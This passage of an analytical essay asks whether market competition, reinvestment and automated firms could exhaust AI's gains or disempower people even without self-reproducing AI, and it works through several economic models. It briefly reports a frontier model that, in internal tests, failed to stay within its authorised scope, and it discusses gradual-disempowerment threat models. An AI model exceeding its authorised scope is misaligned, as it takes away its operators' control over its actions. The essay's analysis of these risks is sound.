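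This is a good reply to the version of the argument in which people fail to notice the problem. It is less convincing where the owners profit and others are harmed, since an AI can serve a mine's shareholders well while polluting somebody else's river. Warnings also help only if the owners can act on them together. If only one company stops polluting, it loses business to its competitors, so the owners would need a binding agreement or a law.

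The production web also shows a limit to the outside check in Patel's essay. Profit and loss keep a company producing what its customers will pay for, but if those customers are mostly other automated companies, it can stay profitable without doing much for people.

The likelihood of Critch's scenario depends partly on how strongly markets select among firms. Companies that keep people in charge would have to lose business faster than they can adapt or governments can respond. The record of ordinary firms suggests that markets rarely act that quickly, although a large enough difference in speed or cost could change this. Imitation could also replace selection. If managers believe that their competitors are about to automate, they may automate first, and the whole industry can change before any company goes bankrupt.

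### Turnover among AI developers

The AI market changes quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into an index of how capable models are. From February 2024 through June 2026, the lead on this index changed hands 17 times, or about once every seven weeks.

Selection is intense among models competing for customers who always want the most capable one. A model that was the best choice in January may have lost the lead twice by May. But the index measures test results, not sales, and a company can keep a customer for years because of its prices, contracts or the trouble of switching.

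The turnover also involves models much more than companies. A developer that loses the lead usually still has the staff, data and money to make another model, and it may regain the lead a few months later. The 17 changes at the top therefore look more like learning within firms, which mattered most in the manufacturing data, than like the market eliminating developers.

Competitors also copy improvements quickly. Epoch AI estimates that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best models by about four months. In the earlier example, the new version of the service needed about 99 months to grow from 1% of the market to 50%. If competitors catch up after four months and the growth rates become equal, the new version's share stops rising at 1.2%.

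The four-month gap therefore limits how much one developer can gain from a small advantage. A developer with a large advantage could still win many customers in that time, and some would stay after competitors had caught up.

### Can a developer afford to hold back?

Hendrycks argues that competition will weaken safety measures. The strongest recent evidence is that in February 2026 Anthropic removed its unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

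Such a condition makes a developer's caution depend on how well its rivals are doing. If two developers with the same policy are equally advanced, neither has to pause, even if both would prefer to. If the lead changes every seven weeks, a developer may rarely be far enough ahead for the condition to apply.

Even after the pledge was dropped, Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks in August 2026 to improve its safeguards. Temporary pauses in part of a company's work set it back much less than an open-ended halt to development, so they are compatible with strong competition.

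OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, is evidence on the other side. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Two days after that report, Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, although it restricted access at first. By early October it was too soon to know whether OpenAI had lost customers by waiting.

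Developers may find this kind of restraint easier because the lead changes often. They regularly fall a few months behind a competitor and recover, so shelving one model need not ruin a company. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. A company that held back every model for a year would be in a much weaker position.

OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to wait, too. Few businesses would want an agent that goes beyond what they have authorised, and another incident like the attack on Hugging Face could lead to lawsuits and new regulation. If the decision protected OpenAI's profits, it shows that markets can reward caution, but not that a company will be cautious when caution is expensive.

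Managers at both companies made these decisions with their competitors, customers and regulators in mind, and both companies stayed in business, so neither decision was a case of the market selecting one firm over another. Competition can therefore influence how AI developers behave long before it drives any of them out of business. A law or a large customer can also influence them by changing the consequences managers expect from taking risks.

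## Could competing firms use up the gains from AI even if no AI reproduces?

Suppose that several firms rent out copies of a bounded service that checks invoices, and that anyone who can pay for the computing can join them. Each copy costs $1 an hour to run. When N copies are running, customers pay

P = 10 − 0.01N

dollars for an hour of a copy's work. The price falls as N rises because firms have to sell the extra hours to customers who need them less. With 100 copies, the price is $9 and each copy makes a profit of $8 an hour, so firms add more. They stop at 900 copies, when the price has fallen to $1 and there is no profit left.

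This is a Malthusian dynamic, although no copy had a drive to reproduce or any control over the process. The service still produces gains, but they go to the customers. Some would have paid nearly $10 for an hour that now costs them $1. Across all 900 copies, customers pay $4,050 an hour less than they would have been willing to pay (half of 900 × $9).

A single firm protected from competitors would maximize its profit by running 450 copies. It would charge $5.50 an hour and make $2,025, while its customers would gain only about $1,012. Free entry eliminates the firm's profit and makes the customers' gain four times as large. Customers also benefit in the earlier example of a program on which they spend a fixed $1 million a month. All the money ends up going to computing, but they get five times as much work for it.

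The reply's conclusion (R5) therefore holds in this market, but for a reason missing from the reply. People stop adding copies when another one is not worth its cost, as R4 requires, but by then the firms have no surplus left. The new wealth remains because competition transfers it to the buyers.

### Spending to beat a rival

Firms can use up the gains from AI if they spend mainly to take business from one another. The economist Gordon Tullock modelled such contests as lotteries, in which each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Suppose four AI companies compete for a market worth $100 billion to the winner. In equilibrium, each spends $18.75 billion, for a total of $75 billion. With n companies, the total is (n − 1)/n of the prize, which comes to $90 billion for ten companies and approaches $100 billion as more join.

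A company that spends less on its own does worse. If it cuts its spending to $10 billion while the other three spend as much as before, its chance of winning falls from 25% to about 15%, and its expected profit falls from $6.25 billion to about $5.1 billion. All four would be better off if they agreed to halve their spending, since each would still have a 25% chance of winning.

Here O5 holds without O4, since every AI system involved can remain a tool. How much society loses depends on what the companies spend the money on. Advertisements that cancel out a rival's are a waste, but a data centre can keep serving customers whichever company wins.

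### Copied services and copied people

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by ems, which are detailed simulations of particular human brains. An em can do a person's job, and an employer who wants another worker can copy one. Hanson expects competition to push ems' wages down close to the cost of the computers they run on, and the ems themselves would feel the fall in earnings.

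If the 900 copies in the invoice market were ems, the customers would still gain $4,050 an hour, but the $1 would be a wage that gave each of 900 minds just enough to stay in existence. A bounded service has no use for income beyond its running cost, so no copy becomes poor when earnings fall to $1. Ems would also inherit human motives, so the claim that bounded services have no drive to reproduce (R3) would not apply to them.

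But people who do the same work as an AI service can become poor. A clerk who used to check invoices for $9 an hour can't live on $1 an hour. If she finds another job, she shares in the gain whenever she buys something the service has made cheaper. But if AI services can do every job she can do for less than it costs her to live, lower prices help her little.

### Owners who reinvest

The $1 running cost pays for chips, electricity and buildings, so their owners earn a return even when profit in the invoice market is zero. Owners who reinvest most of that return will outgrow those who spend it, which could favour expansion even if no AI reproduces.

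Suppose all owners earn 10% a year. A thrifty group reinvests 90% of its earnings, so its wealth grows by 9% a year. Everyone else reinvests 30%, for growth of 3%. If the thrifty group starts with 1% of the wealth, it catches up when

(1.09/1.03)^t = 99,

which takes about 81 years. If owners earn 50% a year instead, the two rates are 45% and 15%, and the thrifty group catches up in about 20 years. At a return of 2% it would need nearly 390.

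In the 10% case, owners together spend 69% of their income at the start and 40% when the two groups have equal wealth. Eventually they spend about 10% and put the rest into further expansion. This is close to the Malthusian outcome, even though every AI service may still be carrying out bounded tasks.

The owners who spend more still get richer, however. By the time the thrifty group catches up with them, their wealth and spending have both grown elevenfold. Their share of the economy has shrunk, which matters a great deal for who controls the economy but less for how well they live.

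The model also assumes that each group keeps its habits for 81 years. If a thrifty founder has extravagant grandchildren, the habit does not last long enough for its effects to add up. A fund with a written rule about reinvestment could follow that rule for much longer, especially if software ran the fund. At a return of 50%, the result might come within the founder's lifetime.

### Which investors survive

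In *Market Competition and Selection*, the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2007) summarise their earlier result that if only one investor both saves at the highest rate and divides the savings according to the true probabilities of events, that investor can end up with all the wealth.

In later work they allow investors to choose how much to save. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give each investor a survival index,

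s = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q).

The discount factor β measures patience. An investor with a β of 0.95 values consumption next year at 95% of the same consumption now. The sum runs over all possible events, where p is an event's true probability and q is the probability the investor gives it. It is zero for correct beliefs and grows as beliefs get worse. Any investor whose index is below the highest vanishes, meaning that their consumption approaches zero over time.

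Patience can make up for mistaken beliefs. Suppose two investors bet once a year on a fair coin. The first has correct beliefs and a β of 0.95, which gives an index of about −0.051. The second thinks that heads has a 60% chance but has a β of 0.98. The mistaken belief lowers the second investor's index by about 0.020, to about −0.041. That is still higher than the first investor's index, so the second investor ends up with all the wealth.

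This supports the reinvestment model, but Blume and Easley's investors vanish, whereas the big spenders in that model get richer. The results differ because Blume and Easley assume that the total amount available to consume stays below a fixed ceiling, so one investor's growing share must eventually leave less for the others. They note that their conclusions still hold if the ceiling rises slowly enough but may fail if it rises too fast. AI-driven growth could easily be too fast, at least until it reached a limit such as the supply of energy.

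They also assume that investors live forever and that markets are complete, which means people can trade claims on every possible event. Blume and Easley (2006) show in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that selection for accurate beliefs can fail when markets are incomplete. For example, if optimists bid up the shares of AI companies, more sober investors may sensibly decide that saving isn't worthwhile and spend their money instead. The optimists may then end up with the wealth because the sober investors save so little.

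Selection among investors can also be too slow to matter. In the coin example, the mistaken investor would need roughly 430 years to go from 1% of the wealth to half. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) used realistic values in a similar model and called the process "excessively slow". But it also found that slight differences in preferences can let an investor with badly wrong beliefs dominate. The main lesson for AI is that wealth need not go to whoever best understands what AI can do for people.

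Market selection doesn't require reproduction. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, describe their models as "distinctly not biological" and see no clear counterpart in them to genes. In these models, wealth moves towards some ways of investing and away from others. Evidence that AI services don't reproduce therefore doesn't count against selection among their owners.

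According to Blume and Easley, the economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed that firms which maximise the value of dividends to their owners will almost surely fail eventually. Such a firm pays out any reserves above a certain level. If that level is $50 million, five consecutive losses of $10 million will bankrupt it, and over a long enough time such a run is almost certain to happen. A firm that lets its reserves keep growing has a chance of surviving forever. After a long time, the surviving firms may mostly be those that held back money their owners would have liked to spend. This is a reason to take O5 seriously, though the effect could take a very long time to appear.

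### Companies that sell to one another

*Ascended Economy?*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first, its inventor wants to improve the world, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to football practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots because each change raises profits. Later, an automated investment fund owns it, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies.

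In Alexander's simplest example, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to get steel. Suppose each robot produces 12 tonnes of steel before it wears out, and a new robot takes 10 tonnes to build. Each round then ends with 20% more robots than the last, and the two companies could keep trading until the ore ran out without selling anything to a person. The loop as a whole reproduces even if no AI in it copies itself and every part is a bounded service that carries out orders.

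It is harder to explain how such a loop would start. Alexander points out that the first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so all of them should serve people in the end. Nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one. He also thinks people would still ultimately own the stock, since an automated fund has to get its first money from somebody. One of his readers added that companies can't easily replace consumers because there are billions of them.

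He sees accidents as the main danger. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the people it serves, small mismatches at each layer could add up. If every layer passed on 99% of what the one before it wanted, only 37% would remain after a hundred. But in real supply chains, a company that receives the wrong kind of steel stops buying it, so the mismatches would have to be ones that the next buyer doesn't notice or doesn't mind.

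Alexander doubts that the future will look like this, mainly because he expects a superintelligent AI to emerge before anyone has time to build a whole economy around it. But a growing loop of mines and factories could make people rich if they own the automated companies and can insist on dividends. The danger is that they lose that control, and Dutta and Radner's result suggests that companies that stop paying their owners may last longer than those that keep paying.

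### Bostrom's two scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two ways evolution could eliminate what people value while civilisation went on growing. In the first, people who exist as software buy specialised modules to do more and more of their thinking, and the modules work better than the minds they replace. Over time, society may become rich and complex but have no conscious people left to benefit from it.

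In the second scenario, people who spend time on friendship, art, humour and play, whom Bostrom called "eudaemonic", lose out to people or machines that only work. If the two kinds compete on equal terms and those that only work spend all they earn on making more of themselves, eudaemonic people become a shrinking minority and may disappear.

This second scenario depends heavily on reproduction, because workers who give up everything else gain more copies of themselves. If bounded services did the same work, people could buy the results and spend their evenings playing the piano. The reply is therefore a fairly strong objection to this scenario, as long as people's property is secure.

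In the scenario of outsourced thinking, a company could hand decisions to better and better services, one department at a time, without any of the services reproducing. But conscious people would disappear altogether only if those who kept thinking for themselves lost the means to live, and Bostrom relies on competition among minds that can multiply to explain how that would happen. He thought preventing such outcomes might require a single worldwide authority able to change what evolution rewards.

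### Gradual disempowerment

The more recent *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well because they depended on people to run them. Companies needed workers, who then had money to spend, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, that dependence ends, and people could lose their influence even if AI has no aims of its own.

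In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and household spending makes up roughly 70% of the economy. A person can buy coffee because others grow, ship and brew it, and because an employer pays that person for other work. If wages fell towards zero, most people would need dividends or government payments to keep buying coffee. If they had neither, companies would shift to producing whatever the owners of capital and other automated companies would buy.

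The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than they are now but control a shrinking share of the economy, much like the slower savers in the reinvestment model. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems or their owners outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered whether AI could bring back Malthusian conditions in this way and leave people too weak to defend their property.

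Neither case requires AI that reproduces, since companies can displace workers with copies they make themselves. R3 therefore gives little protection against gradual disempowerment. R4 gives less than it seems to, because the people who decide on each copy do so for a company trying to keep up with its competitors, and nobody decides how many copies are made in total.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the sociologist Petr Jedlička objects that this account includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. Historically, people have also pushed back. He expects strikes, political movements and conflicts between countries to change how AI spreads, perhaps before it can replace most workers. People act on what they believe, as when depositors bring down a sound bank because they think it is failing. If enough workers believed that AI was about to make them unemployable, they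 might force a government to act while they still could.

The criticism is largely fair, although Kulveit and colleagues do explain why resistance might fail. They think that automated police and surveillance could make protest less effective, and that companies profiting from AI could use their money to influence politics. Their argument is strongest once people have lost much of their economic power, and Jedlička's before then. Jedlička does not claim that resistance would lead to a good outcome. It could end in war, or people might defend the AI systems they have grown attached to, as some users defended GPT-4o.

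### When there is much more to share

Drexler is more hopeful about rivalry. In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he argued that the prospect of very large gains should make cooperation more attractive than fighting over shares. The title refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off is called a Pareto improvement.

The argument relies on extra wealth mattering less to people who already have a lot. Suppose two countries each have a wealth of 1 and value it by its natural logarithm, so that every doubling is worth the same. If they fight, the winner takes half of the loser's wealth, leaving the winner with 1.5 and the loser with 0.5. Fighting is worthwhile only for a country with at least a 63% chance of winning.

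Now suppose AI could raise their combined wealth from 2 to 2,000. If they cooperate, each gets 1,000. If they fight, the winner gets 1,999.5 and the loser gets 0.5. A country would now need a 92% chance of winning before it preferred to fight, because winning would only about double its wealth compared with cooperating, while losing would halve it nearly eleven times.

A company that maximises expected profit would not reason this way. It values the second thousand as much as the first, so it would fight whenever its chance of winning was above 50%. Blume and Easley's results are somewhat reassuring, because the investor who wins behaves like someone who values wealth by its logarithm. Investors who repeatedly stake everything on a coin toss eventually go broke. But selection also favours high saving in these results, so it could produce owners who avoid wars and still expand as fast as they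 safely can.

Drexler's argument also concerns people who are deciding whether to cooperate, and firms in an open market may never face that decision. In the invoice market, each firm added copies because they were profitable, and customers gained as a result. In Tullock's contest, the companies would save money by cooperating, but competition law would probably forbid them to agree on how much to spend.

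### Energy, land and status

Some things stay scarce even when thinking becomes cheap. If there is only enough electricity for 600 copies of the invoice service, the price of an hour's work settles at $4 instead of $1. Each copy would still cost $1 an hour to run at ordinary electricity prices, so the firms bid up the price of power until the other $3 goes to the owners of the power supply. Customers gain $1,800 an hour, and the power owners collect another $1,800.

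Scarcity reduces the total gain from $4,050 to $3,600, and half of that goes to people who may have nothing to do with invoices. The firms make zero profit in both cases, so their profits don't show who benefits.

Households would bid for the same power and land. Suppose a family with an income of $40,000 spends $10,000 on things that need a lot of land and energy, such as housing and heating, and $30,000 on everything else. If AI cuts the cost of everything else by 90%, the family needs only $3,000 for it. That leaves $37,000 for housing, heating and the like, so the family can afford its old way of life as long as these cost no more than 3.7 times as much as before. If they cost twice as much, the family is $17,000 better off. If they cost four times as much, it is $3,000 short, even though most of what it buys has become much cheaper.

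The family's position also depends on its income, which the example holds fixed. A family that owns its home and some shares in a power company would gain from the same price rise that hurts a tenant.

Status is even scarcer, because one person can rise in a ranking only if somebody else falls. If the two countries in Drexler's argument cared only about their share of the world's wealth, the country with a 63% chance of winning would still have a reason to fight after a thousandfold increase in that wealth. People and governments do care about rank, so very large gains can weaken the case for rivalry without removing it. The most worrying example is an arms race, in which each side wants to be stronger than the other and so can always use more computing.

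### Taxes, dividends and ownership

A tax on profits would raise nothing in the open invoice market, because firms there make no profits. With a tax of $1 an hour on each copy, firms would run only 800 copies. The government would collect $800 and customers would keep $3,200, for a total of $4,000, which is $50 less than before.

Where electricity limits the number of copies, the government could tax the power owners' extra income instead. If it took $1,500 of the $1,800, the same 600 copies would run at the same price, since the owners would still rather sell the power than leave it unused. The tax might discourage people from building new power stations, so such a tax works best on things nobody can make more of, such as land.

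Governments could also give everyone shares in the automated economy. Alexander suggests that each citizen might receive a few, and he thinks this would be a very good outcome for a while. Its success would depend on how much of the return people spent. Suppose a public fund owns 30% of all capital, earns 10% a year and pays out 70% of its earnings, while private owners earn the same return and reinvest 90% of it. Citizens would notice their payments growing long before they noticed their loss of influence. After 50 years, the fund's yearly payments would have more than quadrupled, but its share of all capital would have fallen to about 2.5%.

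To keep the shares steady, the government would have to tax the private owners' wealth at about 5.5% a year if it paid out all the proceeds for people to spend. The rate could be lower if some of the money went into the fund. Either way, the owners would have a strong reason to oppose the tax or move to another country. Kulveit and colleagues recommend taxing AI revenues but warn that such measures will probably delay the problem at best, because countries that give up some of the gains from AI could fall behind those that don't.

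They also raise a problem with relying on governments. States that live on oil money tend to listen less to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could also become less responsive, while its citizens depended on its payments. Broad ownership avoids some of this because shareholders have a legal claim to their income. But Kulveit and colleagues point to an argument that owning capital does not guarantee power in a period of rapid growth, as England's landed aristocrats found when industrialists overtook them, although many of the aristocrats remained rich.

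### Falling prices and rising investment

The price of a fixed level of AI capability has fallen quickly, as the free-entry model would predict. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on a test was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for leading models. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed a roughly threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms.

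These figures are good evidence that AI companies have not been able to keep the gains from older models to themselves, but weaker evidence of how much customers have gained. If the cost of running the invoice service fell from $1 to 10 cents, the price would fall by 90%, but customers' gain would rise only from $4,050 to about $4,900 an hour, because the customers who valued the service most were already getting it cheaply. Many customers also move to newer, more expensive models as soon as they can, so their bills may rise even as the price of last year's capability falls sharply.

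We also can't tell from prices who ultimately benefits. If a bank buys cheaper AI and faces little competition, its shareholders may keep the savings. Some AI companies may also be selling below cost to win customers, in which case investors are temporarily funding part of the customers' gain.

According to Tom's Hardware, after their first-quarter results Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. This looks like an example of O5, with firms putting their money into expansion. But the total includes projects that have little to do with AI, and much of the money comes from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping, so it doesn't measure how much of the surplus from AI goes back into AI.

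We also can't tell from the total whether the companies are racing or responding to demand. If customers will pay for the new data centres, the companies are doing what the invoice firms did when they grew from 100 copies to 900. If each company is building mainly to stop another from winning the market, the spending is closer to Tullock's contest. If new data centres stopped paying for themselves, companies responding to demand would cut back, while companies in a race might keep building for as long as their rivals did.
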